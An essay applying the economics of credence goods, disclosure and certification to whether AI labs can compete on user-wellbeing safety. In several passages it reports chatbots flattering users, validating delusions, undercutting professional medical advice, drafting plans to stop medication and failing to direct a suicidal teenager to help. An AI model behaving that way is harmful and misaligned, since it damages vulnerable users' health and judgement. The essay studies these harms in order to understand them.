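# Can User-Wellbeing Safety Become a Competitive Differentiator Among AI Labs?

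## What wellbeing safety is and why users cannot check it

Wellbeing safety is how well a chatbot avoids harming its user's mental health, relationships, judgement and independence. It concerns the interaction between an AI system and its user, unlike other areas of AI safety, such as preventing help with weapons or cyberattacks. AI labs, the companies that train the leading models, compete for many of the same customers with similar products. A lab whose chatbot treats people better could hope to make wellbeing safety a differentiator, a feature that leads buyers to choose its product over a competitor's. But buyers would need to know which chatbot is better, and they can't check most of the important aspects of wellbeing safety.

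### The parts of wellbeing safety

The most urgent part of wellbeing safety is how a model responds to a user who is suicidal or delusional. In a sample conversation from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a user believes that aircraft over their house are stealing their thoughts and planting new ones. OpenAI wants its model to take the fear seriously, say clearly that no aircraft can do this, and suggest talking to a friend or a doctor. A poor reply would treat the belief as true, for example by asking what the aircraft want.

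Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than is warranted. In *No license required*, consumer advocates Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested five "therapist" characters on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personalities. Their test user complained about antidepressants and professionals, and one reply began, "Forget the professional advice for a moment."

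The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes emotional dependence as involving intense need and craving and an unhealthy pattern of submission. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In the most extreme cases, people consulted it before almost every action, with questions like "should I shower or eat first".

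Some of the harm comes from the product around the model, when its design prolongs use. Hengesbach and Winters point out that Character.AI leaves timestamps out of its chats and emails users to draw them back into a conversation.

Protection of minors includes age checks, stricter limits for young users and parental controls. Adam Raine was sixteen when he died by suicide in April 2025. According to *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026), he had repeatedly confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, which did not encourage him to seek professional help; his family has sued OpenAI. Controls that alert parents to signs of acute distress are meant for cases like his.

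### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. In 1970, Phillip Nelson first distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which show only in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a good with search qualities and wine as an example of one with experience qualities. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Its typical case is a car repair, after which the car runs again but the owner still cannot tell whether it needed the new part. This kind of ignorance can harm buyers. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that the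 average person is a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

Users can inspect only a little of wellbeing safety before purchase. Parents can compare two products' parental controls in an evening by reading what settings each offers. An annoying refusal is an experience quality, one that users discover through use. Someone who asks a harmless question about a medicine and gets a helpline number notices at once. Users may also notice crude flattery, though it would take experiments to show how reliably they recognise it.

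Crisis failures are too rare for most users to discover through their own experience. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is roughly 1.2 million people. But any one user will probably never be among them, and a user who is will be in no state to compare products. OpenAI also scored its models on more than 1,000 mental-health conversations chosen for their difficulty. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 27% of the time and the October version 92%, a change that hardly anyone who used both can have noticed.

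A cautious buyer would not learn much from a test message either. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that safeguards could break down as a conversation grew longer. When Hengesbach and Winters tested chatbot characters, the characters at first discouraged the test user from stopping medication abruptly, but two later drew up personal plans for tapering off it under the chatbot's supervision.

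Users cannot check for slow dependence either, but for a different reason. It builds up over weeks, no single conversation shows it, and users cannot know how they would have fared without the chatbot. Both crisis handling and dependence are therefore credence attributes, qualities that buyers cannot check even after using the product.

*AI Certification* (2021), a paper on how certificates could inform buyers of AI, distinguishes credence attributes, which outside parties can detect only as trends over repeated observations, from "Potemkin" attributes, which require insider information. A tester who runs a thousand simulated crises can learn how a chatbot tends to respond, which no single customer can. The share of real users who grow dependent seems to be a Potemkin attribute. OpenAI could estimate its percentages because it holds the conversations, and nobody outside has a comparable count.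 *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), which examines 185 self-selected reports of harm, gives the lack of surveillance data as a reason for studying such reports.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) examines what happens to quality when buyers cannot see it. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In Akerlof's model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at exactly its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all cars must have the same price, *p*. Only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of *p*. At a price of 1, for example, the average quality is 0.5 and buyers will pay at most 0.75. Whatever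 the price, buyers will pay less than that for the cars on offer, so no car sells.

Chatbots will not disappear from the market in this way, because people choose them largely for things they can judge, such as whether the code runs. But Akerlof's argument still applies to wellbeing safety, which users cannot judge. He observes that when buyers judge quality by a statistic for a whole group of sellers, the returns to good quality go mainly to the group rather than to the individual seller. If people form one opinion of "chatbots", a lab that spends heavily on crisis handling improves its rivals' reputation along with its own. The lab also cannot easily charge for this work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that consumers who cannot assess how risky an AI system is cannot adjust what they will pay for it. Labs will therefore probably invest too little in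 wellbeing safety, even if the market otherwise works well.

Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name works partly because disappointed customers can retaliate by buying elsewhere. This remedy is weaker for wellbeing safety than for used cars, because a user whose chatbot has quietly confirmed a false belief may never be disappointed, whereas the owner of a bad car finds out within months.

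A chatbot can also have the mechanic's conflict of interest. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) attribute fraud in the markets Darby and Karni described to the combination of customers who cannot assess what service they need and experts who both diagnose the need and supply the service. A chatbot is in that expert's position whenever a lonely user asks it whether to keep talking or call a friend. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can keep such experts honest if customers are alike, if getting diagnosis and treatment together is much cheaper than getting them separately, and if customers can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable when it is inadequate. Chatbot users differ widely, they can seldom verify this kind of service, and courts are still working out who is liable.

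### Why satisfaction misleads

User satisfaction may be a misleading sign of wellbeing safety, although companies and customers can usually use it to judge a product's quality. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines well-being by a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, which can differ from how a conversation feels at the time.

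The best evidence on whether users can check wellbeing safety comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in Claude. Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to flag conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. In the few cases where the text contained signs of actual harm, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was well below the baseline when users had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then regretted it, but above the baseline when they had adopted false beliefs. Users marked the chatbot down when they recognised the harm, and those with a new conspiracy theory mostly went on believing it.

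These data are limited because only some users give ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Still, they cast doubt on user ratings as a guide to wellbeing safety, both for prospective customers and for labs. Labs have long trained models on human preferences between replies, so a preference for validation can carry over into the models. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to select replies, the share of harmful replies neither rose nor fell much. That is better than user approval alone would predict, but it offers little protection.

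Users, meanwhile, easily notice the drawbacks of caution. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it turned cold. When a lab tightens its safeguards, the users it annoys will complain, but it will very seldom hear from those it protects.

### Who buys, and how labs earn

Adults who pay for a chatbot are judging a product that may be affecting their judgement. Parents and schools also choose chatbots for children. Parents rarely see the conversations, but they do see the controls and have a strong reason to care. Hengesbach and Winters cite a survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, in which nearly 75% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. Unlike most parents, schools can demand documents from a supplier before signing a contract.

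Employers mostly buy help with work, while Sharma and colleagues found the worrying conversations concentrated in areas such as relationships, lifestyle and health. An employer's interest in wellbeing safety probably comes from its legal exposure. App developers, who pay for access to a lab's model and build products on it, have the skill to run thousands of test conversations before choosing. They may also be held responsible for the result, as when a court in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for misinformation from its chatbot. But a developer of companion apps might want a model that users find hard to leave. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that a stronger commitment to user welfare may win over "safety-conscious consumers, enterprises and regulators". This is a reasonable conjecture, but these groups are quite different.

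How a lab earns money affects what it gains from a dependent user. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of chat uses computing power and brings in no extra revenue, but the lab still benefits from attachment because it helps keep customers from cancelling. Advertising ties income much more closely to engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. Character.AI has used both models. Free users saw pop-up ads, and the paid tier removed them and added better memory, which can deepen attachment.

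Business sales weaken the link between engagement and revenue, since the organisation that renews the contract is not the person in the conversation. But Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing, which is common where developers pay by the amount of text, still rewards continued interaction even when less would serve the user better. OpenAI's income is shifting towards business sales. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and business customers supplied more than half of it, as reported by Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*. This shift gives the company less reason to maximise time spent chatting, but it also shrinks the share of sales that a reputation for looking after lonely or distressed users could plausibly affect.

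### Five conditions

Wellbeing safety can become a differentiator only if five conditions all hold. Informed buyers, for instance, may not act on what they know. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) let people delegate decisions to AI systems in a simulated market. With full information, participants avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

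1. Products differ. The evidence would be identical test conversations run on several labs' chatbots, with gaps between them larger than the variation from one run to the next.
2. The difference can be measured. This calls for agreement among expert judges (the clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time) and for signs that a better score goes with less harm to real users.
3. Buyers learn of it. Surveys could establish whether parents, schools and other buyers have come across a rating and understood it.
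4. Buyers choose by it. Choice experiments, in which people pick between made-up products so that researchers can estimate the value of each feature, bear on this, and records of sales and cancellations bear on it more directly.
5. The gain exceeds the cost. One would have to set the customers and contracts that a lab wins by its wellbeing safety against the money it spends on the work and the engagement it gives up.

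## Theory: when companies reveal quality on their own

A lab that does well on wellbeing safety could publish the evidence. According to a well-known argument in economics, nearly every company will publish evidence of its quality out of self-interest, without a law or outside tester forcing it to. If that were true of AI labs, the third condition (buyers learn of it) would largely be met through the labs' own disclosures.

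### Unraveling

Economists call this argument unraveling. Its standard form comes from Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may tell buyers less than he knows. If a label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". They should also conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and prints the true number. Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, and Grossman shows that the argument holds even when the seller is a monopolist.

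When there are many firms, the best disclose their quality first and lower-quality firms follow. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and proving quality is free. If no firm disclosed, buyers would pay 50 for any product, so every firm above 50 would gain by proving its quality. The remaining firms' quality would average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, then those above 12.5, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain.

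Fewer firms disclose if proof costs money. Suppose it costs 10, and let *t* be the quality at which a firm does equally well either way. The silent firms then lie between 0 and *t*, and buyers pay their average, *t*/2. A firm at *t* earns *t* − 10 if it proves its quality, so:

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 20.

Firms below 20 stay silent and sell for 10. Nobody is fooled, since their products are worth 10 on average.

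Now suppose that half the buyers naively assume a silent firm is average and will pay 50, while the other half still reason correctly and pay *t*/2. If the firm can charge each group what it will pay, its average price is 25 + *t*/4, and the cutoff moves:

*t* − 10 = 25 + *t*/4, so ¾*t* = 35 and *t* ≈ 47.

Almost half of all firms now keep quiet. Their products are worth about 23 on average, less than half of what the naive buyers pay. Even if proof were free, buyers' naivety would keep firms with products worth less than 33 quiet.

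Firms also disclose less when buyers care only a little about the quality in question. Suppose again that buyers are attentive and disclosure costs 10, but that buyers pay only 0.2 for each point of quality because they choose the product mainly for other reasons. If all firms are silent, this quality adds 10 to the price. The best firm could raise that to 20 by proving its score of 100, but the proof would cost as much as the firm gained, so no firm discloses. For chatbots, the third condition therefore depends partly on the fourth, because labs have little reason to tell buyers about a quality that barely affects their choices.

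### Unraveling among AI labs

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the theory and evidence, lists eight assumptions behind full unraveling and calls several of them strong. For AI labs, the most doubtful are that firms can prove their quality, that everyone judges quality on the same scale, that disclosure costs little, and that buyers notice when a firm doesn't disclose.

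Grossman separates claims that a third party can check, such as the weight of a diamond, from claims like "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can check because nobody has defined "best". A lab's statement that it cares about its users is also too vague to check. But a lab could publish its test conversations, scoring rules and results, so that anyone with access to the model could repeat the test. That would be strong evidence of how the model handles simulated crises, but it would not show how many real users grow dependent, which the lab itself may not know. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which a duty to disclose leads firms to investigate less, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects so that it has fewer to report.

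Labs also lack a common scale. In Grossman's example, buyers can infer that "at least six apples" means exactly six only because they know the seller could have written "seven". A parent who reads OpenAI's figure of 92% for crisis handling can't tell whether a rival would have scored 60% or 99% on the same conversations. Wellbeing safety also has several parts, so each lab can publish the measure on which it looks best. Grossman concedes that the argument weakens when buyers don't know what to ask, and few parents would think to ask how a chatbot treats a delusional teenager after two hundred messages.

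For a company with hundreds of millions of users, testing costs little per user. The larger drawbacks come from publishing the results. A lab that publishes a good score may have to publish the next one, which could be worse, and plaintiffs' lawyers could use any failure rate it admits against it. Disclosure can also reduce demand for a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to discuss long-term harm, even if its own cigarettes were less harmful than others. Similarly, a lab that advertises how rarely its chatbot mishandles suicidal users is telling many people for the first time that chatbots do this.

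In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a laboratory game to test whether people treat silence as bad news. Senders held private information and could disclose it to receivers, who had to act on what they learned. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, so they had good reason to expect to benefit from silence. We can't infer from a laboratory game what share of chatbot users is naive, but the finding about feedback is worrying because wellbeing safety is largely a credence attribute and users rarely find out that they guessed wrong.

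Sales data suggest the same thing. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off, although printing it would have cost almost nothing. When the law forced them to print it, the fattiest dressings lost significant sales, according to a study that Dranove and Jin cite. If buyers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels should not have reduced sales.

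Competition doesn't reliably lead companies to disclose their quality. Only about half of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, chose to publish quality data through the industry's main accreditor. Cost was not the main reason the others didn't, since some had already reported their data and told the accreditor to keep them private. Early disclosers tended to operate in highly competitive markets, yet the overall rate of disclosure was lower in such markets. Jin, who did this research, attributes this to firms' wish to differ from one another. Once one insurer is known for high quality, a rival may prefer to compete on something else. In some models of two competing firms, both hide their quality even when disclosure is free, because easy comparison would start a price war. A handful of large AI labs could end up in a similar position, with one known for handling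 users' distress carefully and the others competing on coding or price.

Dranove and Jin conclude that unraveling often fails in practice, which creates a need for disclosure by third parties, but not that governments should always mandate disclosure. When firms stay silent only because of the cost of disclosing, as in the example with the cutoff at 20, forcing them to disclose costs more than it is worth. The case for mandatory disclosure is stronger when buyers misread silence and overpay as a result.

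Large buyers could recreate some of Grossman's conditions. A school district could ask every bidder for results on the same test and treat a missing result as the worst score. This would make the results comparable and penalize labs for withholding them, though only labs that want the contract.

### Reputation and price premiums

A company that can't prove its quality may still keep it high for fear of losing customers. In Klein and Leffler's model (*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, 1981), a firm that promises high quality can secretly supply the minimum for one period and charge the full price. Buyers then find out, tell one another and never come back. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of producing high quality, the firm has no future profit to lose, so it cheats. To get high quality, buyers therefore have to pay a premium above cost, which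 gives the firm future profit to protect.

The threat is powerful when buyers discover cheating at once. Suppose they discover it with probability *d* each year, and the interest rate is *r*. An honest profit of 1 a year is worth 1/*r* today, while a cheating profit of *g* a year is worth *g*/(*r* + *d*), since the risk of discovery acts like extra interest. Honesty is more profitable only while *g* is below 1 + *d*/*r*. At 5% interest, this limit is 21 times the honest profit if discovery is certain, 3 times if the chance is 10% a year, and 1.2 times if it is 1%. A lab that could raise its profit by a quarter with a more flattering chatbot would resist in the first two cases and give in in the third.

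Crisis failures are rare for any one user, but a large company is bound to have some, and the chat logs survive. A few become public, as Adam Raine's case did, so concern for its reputation gives a lab a real reason to prevent the worst failures. Publicity is much less useful to buyers, who hear about individual tragedies but not rates. At the same level of safety, a lab with ten times as many users will have roughly ten times as many tragedies, so buyers who judge by headlines may penalize labs for being large. Slow dependence or a gradually distorted view of one's marriage may produce no event to report, so *d* is close to zero for these harms.

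A new firm also can't charge a premium until buyers have learned that it is good, so it has to supply high quality at a low price and recover the loss later. This is a sensible investment for a restaurant, because guests can taste the food, but a lab that invests in preventing dependence might wait indefinitely for its users to notice. Many chatbot users also pay nothing, so the only "premium" from them is whatever the lab expects to earn through advertising or a later subscription.

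### Warranties and accepted liability

Grossman proposes that sellers offer a warranty when quality is too costly to prove. The workmanship of a car is hard to describe, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. If a breakdown costs the owner $1,000, a full warranty costs the maker $10 per car when 1% break down and $100 when 10% do. The warranty covers the owner's loss in either case, so the buyer doesn't need to know how likely the car is to break down. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to profit from low quality, and they refuse the deal.

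To reveal quality, a warranty must cover an event that both sides can verify and whose probability depends only on the seller. A mental-health crisis meets neither requirement well. Its likelihood depends heavily on the user's illness and circumstances, and experts can disagree for years about what the chatbot contributed. Doctors face the same difficulty, and Dranove and Jin note that warranties for hospital care are almost unheard of. Even for ordinary goods, warranties tend to cover complete failure and leave out smaller differences in quality. They may also end too soon. If a washing machine is supposed to last about ten years but has a one-year guarantee, its maker can still save money by using parts that fail in the third year.

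Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more. You can insure your house against theft, for example, but usually not with the company that sold you the burglar alarm. You can't learn anything about the alarm from an ordinary insurer's policy unless the insurer knows which alarms work and sets its prices accordingly.

A lab could get around part of the problem by guaranteeing what its model writes instead of what happens to the user. It might promise a fixed payment whenever the model gives instructions for self-harm to someone who has said they want to die. The lab could settle most claims by reading the transcript, although it would have to exclude people who tricked the model. This promise would be believable for crisis handling, where a single reply can be plainly wrong, but no lab could write a similar one for dependence, because no single reply causes it.

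Legal liability can give every lab a reason to be careful, but a rule that applies equally to all of them doesn't help buyers tell them apart. A lab would stand out only by accepting more liability than the law requires, for instance by dropping a clause in its terms of service that caps damages. Buyers could reasonably take this as evidence that the lab's safeguards work, because dropping the cap would cost it little if they did and a great deal if they didn't.

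### Costly commitments

A lab can also reveal quality by giving up income that a less careful competitor would want to keep. The clearest example is refusing to carry ads. Suppose a public pledge to do so wins a lab trust worth $10 a year per user. Ads would earn $6 a year per user on a restrained chatbot and $15 on one designed to prolong every conversation. Only the restrained lab gains by making the pledge, so buyers can infer from it that the lab's chatbot is restrained. If ads on the other chatbot would earn only $8, both labs would make the pledge, and buyers couldn't use it to tell the two products apart.

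Anyone can see whether a lab keeps its pledge to run no advertisements in its consumer app. The pledge helps with harms that are otherwise hard to trace, such as dependence, because it removes one motive for causing them. Subscriptions still reward attachment, though, and the pledge has almost no effect on whether the model recognises a psychotic user. It is weaker evidence when the company earns most of its money from businesses, because such a company gives up little by refusing advertisements. The company could also change its mind, so a pledge is worth more to buyers in a contract that promises a refund if the company breaks it than in a blog post.

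### Competition without disclosure

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful argument that doesn't depend on companies announcing their quality. It shows that a user can do almost as well with several self-interested AI providers as with one that fully shares the user's goals, provided the providers' biases offset one another.

In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI models, each financed by a different drug company. Each model's goals include the patient's recovery but also favour its sponsor's drug. No single model's goals match the doctor's, but their average does because the preferences for particular drugs cancel out. Formally, the user and every provider score each possible outcome from 0 to 1. The key assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' scores, shifted by a constant if necessary, stays within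 a small error ε of the user's score for every outcome.

In the version closest to a consumer market, each provider first fixes how its model will converse. The user then works out how well she would do with each model across all the situations she might face, and picks the best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its model while the others keep theirs, her expected score is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would give her.

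Suppose her outcome were more than 2ε worse for her than her ideal one. Any provider could then switch to the conversation policy that is ideal for her, and she would choose it. In equilibrium no provider wants to switch, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as her ideal one. The same must hold for the weighted average of their scores. That average is within ε of her own score, so the present outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her than the ideal, which contradicts the assumption.

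Collina and colleagues also tested whether biases offset one another in practice. They had a language model rate films under 100 variations of a prompt and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted combination had an error 71–75% lower than the best single variation. On moral judgements the reduction was about 52%, with another prompted model standing in for the human. These experiments support the idea that scattered errors cancel, but commercial interests are less scattered. If every lab profits from longer conversations, any weighted average of their models will still favour them. Suppose each provider values an evening of chatting 0.3 more than the user does and otherwise agrees with her. Then ε is 0.15, and the guarantee allows her to fall short by 0.3, the full size of the bias.

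Competition might still reduce manipulation even if all labs want engagement. Providers in the model care what the user does whether or not she chooses them, whereas a real lab earns money mainly from its own customers. A lab she hadn't chosen would therefore gain by winning her over with a slightly less manipulative chatbot, and competitors could keep responding to one another in the same way. But they would do so only if she could tell which chatbot was less manipulative.

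The model assumes that the user knows how each AI will converse and can calculate what each is worth to her. An employer or an app developer might come close after a long trial, and Collina and colleagues mention an employer that signs with one provider after a period of evaluation. An ordinary user can't judge in advance how an AI will handle a rare crisis or whether she will slowly come to depend on it. She may also choose an AI by how its conversations feel. The same mathematics would then apply to her satisfaction instead of her interests, and competition would drive labs towards whatever pleases her. Her satisfaction and her interests can differ, as the ratings by Claude's users suggest.

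In another version of the model, the user consults every provider before acting, which is easier for real users to imitate. Someone whose chatbot has encouraged them to stop taking a medicine can put the same question to two others in a few minutes, or show them the first answer and ask for criticism. Comparing answers helps if the chatbots have different faults, but does little if they all flatter the user. The user must also still have enough doubt to ask.

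## Theory: what outside raters add and how scores distort effort

An outside rater is an organisation other than the seller that tests a product and publishes a grade, score or certificate. It can run identical conversations on every lab's model, which most users will never do, and so give buyers a common scale that the labs' own figures lack. Labs can't avoid being rated by staying silent, because a rater can usually buy access to a chatbot like any other customer.

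*Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) distinguishes two services that a certifier can provide: revealing what the seller already knows and discovering what nobody knew. The owner of a used car may have a good idea of whether it is a lemon, but a precise measurement of its tyre wear gives even her new information. Similarly, a lab probably knows how its model handles simulated crises, but a rater that measured how many users become dependent over a year would add new information.

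### What a rater wants

A profit-maximizing rater may tell buyers very little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still take a large share of the value that trade creates.

Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. A certifier sells a seal to any firm for 50, without testing anything. Buyers assume that a product without the seal is worthless, so almost every firm buys it. Buyers then learn nothing from the seal, so they pay the average of 50, all of which goes to the certifier. Celik and Strausz work through a case like this and conclude that the certifier creates no value.

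Like unraveling, the scheme relies on buyers being sceptical when a seller stays silent. If half the buyers would pay 50 for a product with no seal, it earns 25 on average, and the certifier can charge only 25 for its empty seal.

In other models, certifiers have more reason to inform buyers. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. *Certification Disclosure and Informational Efficiency* (Guerra, 2001) showed that even a monopolist may disclose more when buyers have their own rough estimates of quality. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* (Quesada and Peyrache, 2003) found that when buyers dislike risk, a monopoly certifier reveals the exact quality of every seller above a threshold and nothing about the rest. When firms can choose their quality, a certifier gives them a reason to raise it, but *Strategic Certification and Provision of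 Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) found that quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

Celik and Strausz model a monopolist certifier that offers certificates at different prices. Sellers who think better of their product choose more expensive ones, so their choice reveals what they know. But the monopolist holds back on new testing. If it offered weak sellers an accurate test, strong sellers would want the same cheap certificate, since they are more likely to do well on the test. The certifier would then have to discount the expensive certificate to keep them buying it. In one example, it does no new testing. If a wellbeing certifier behaved this way, it would neglect the measurements that are most lacking, such as those of long-run dependence. Celik and Strausz suggest that regulators should encourage the collection of new information.

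### Exact scores, coarse grades and pass marks

Even a rater that only wants to inform the public may have reason to withhold exact scores. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that coarse grades such as "pass" can attract middling-quality firms that would otherwise refuse to take part.

Suppose applying for a rating costs a firm 10. With exact scores, only firms with quality above 20 apply, as in the earlier example of costly disclosure. Now suppose the rater reports only "pass" for quality between 10 and 20 and exact scores above that. A firm that passes sells for 15, the average of its group, while a firm that doesn't apply sells for 5. The difference of 10 just covers the cost, so every firm above 10 applies. Buyers don't learn the exact quality of firms between 10 and 20 but can now tell them from the worst ones, and their average squared error falls by three quarters.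 A plain pass-fail grade with the mark at 50 gives much less detail, so it beats exact scores only if applying costs more than about 31.

The argument for coarse grades depends on the rater needing the firms' cooperation. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in richer countries gave exact or fine grades, while all five compulsory labels did. Camera reviewers don't need the makers' permission either, and they tend to publish detailed scores. The same is true of a rater that tests chatbots through ordinary accounts: it doesn't need the labs' permission, so it has little reason to be vague. But it might have to offer coarse grades to persuade labs to share data on real users.

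Coarse grades can also keep parents from mistaking luck for a real difference between labs. If two labs score 83 and 85 on a test whose results vary by 4 points from run to run, a ranking would lead parents to prefer one for no good reason.

A pass mark affects how hard labs work as well as what buyers learn. Suppose the mark is 80, a pass is worth 10 to a lab, and each extra point costs it 1. A lab at 75 will spend 5 to pass. A lab at 60 would have to spend 20, so it does nothing. Labs that start between 70 and 80 all end up at exactly 80. A lab at 95 earns no more from the grade than one at 80, so it may let its score fall to 80 if the last 15 points are expensive to maintain.

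Exact scores would reward the lab that scores 95, but they might not lead any other lab to improve. If each point cost a lab 1 to gain and buyers paid only 0.5 for it, no lab would try to raise its score. A pass mark concentrates the reward at the threshold, where it can be large enough to make improvement worthwhile. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) showed that, under standard assumptions, simple rules such as pass-fail are best when certification is also meant to encourage higher quality.

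How strict a certification is matters too. Strict requirements probably help buyers most where they care most about quality, according to the American Economic Association's summary of *Raising the Bar* (2023), a study of certification thresholds. Hui, one of the researchers, gives ride-hailing as a case for a lower bar, because passengers mainly need protection from very bad drivers. A low bar for chatbots could expose the worst companion apps, but if all the large labs cleared it, none could use it to stand out.

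In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, Saeedi and Shourideh (2020) connect the best grading scheme to the kind of work a rater wants to encourage. If effort raises results across the board, the rater should publish every score. In maintenance work, careful effort mostly prevents bad results and a very high score is partly luck, so the rater encourages the most effort by publishing low scores in full and giving all high scores the same top grade. For innovative work, which can produce both breakthroughs and failures, the rater should group low scores together so that firms aren't afraid to try. Crisis handling looks more like maintenance, so a rater following this advice would publish the details of every serious failure but not rank the best labs against each other, even though labs would most like to advertise a top ranking.

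### Who pays the rater

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a rater whose customers are the firms it rates. A company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency names its fee, examines the investment and shows the company its report. The company pays only if it wants the report published, so the agency earns its fee only by giving good reports. If it calls a bad investment good and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on.

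The agency inflates its ratings when the fee exceeds its expected loss from a damaged reputation. If getting caught would cost it 100 and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected loss is 20, so it will be honest for a fee of 15 but not for a fee of 25. Companies are willing to pay for inflated ratings because some investors take ratings at face value, and an inflated rating is worth more when there are more of these investors. More accurate testing could increase or reduce rating inflation, since it makes a good rating more valuable to trusting investors but also makes a lie easier to detect.

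Wellbeing ratings would probably suffer more from this problem than bond ratings. A default is public and can discredit the rater, but users may slowly become dependent on an AI without any event that exposes a bad rating. If the chance of getting caught were 2%, the agency in the example would be honest only for fees below 2. Bolton and colleagues also find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for their most important customers. Because there are only a few large AI labs, each would be an important customer to any rater that depended on their fees.

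Sellers can get flattering grades even when every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assume that each rating agency gives an unbiased forecast but that sellers can shop for the most favorable one. They argue that shopping becomes worthwhile as products grow more complex, because raters then disagree more. If a chatbot's true score is 70 and each rater is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low, one rater gives 70 on average. A lab that hires two raters and publishes the better result averages 75, and with three it averages 77.5. If the raters' errors were only 2 points, hiring three would gain the lab just 1.5. Labs have plenty of room to shop for wellbeing safety scores, since even clinicians who grade the same replies often disagree.

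Economists disagree about whether reputation keeps raters honest. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue that it does, even when rated companies pay for their ratings. In the model of Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, reputation works only if the agency earns a large enough share of its income from sources other than rating complex products. An agency that lives mainly on such ratings becomes certain to inflate them once its reputation is good enough. By this reasoning, a long-established reviewer of films and games that also rates chatbots has much more to lose from a scandal than a start-up that only certifies AI labs. A VoxEU column adds that caring about one's reputation is different from caring about reliable ratings. A rater might hesitate to fail a chatbot that everyone else considers safe, for fear of looking incompetent.

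One remedy is to make companies pay the rating agency in advance, whatever the result. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but companies can still hide bad ones, so the agency must also publish every rating that a company orders. An agency that has already been paid can then save money by testing less, so someone has to check its methods.

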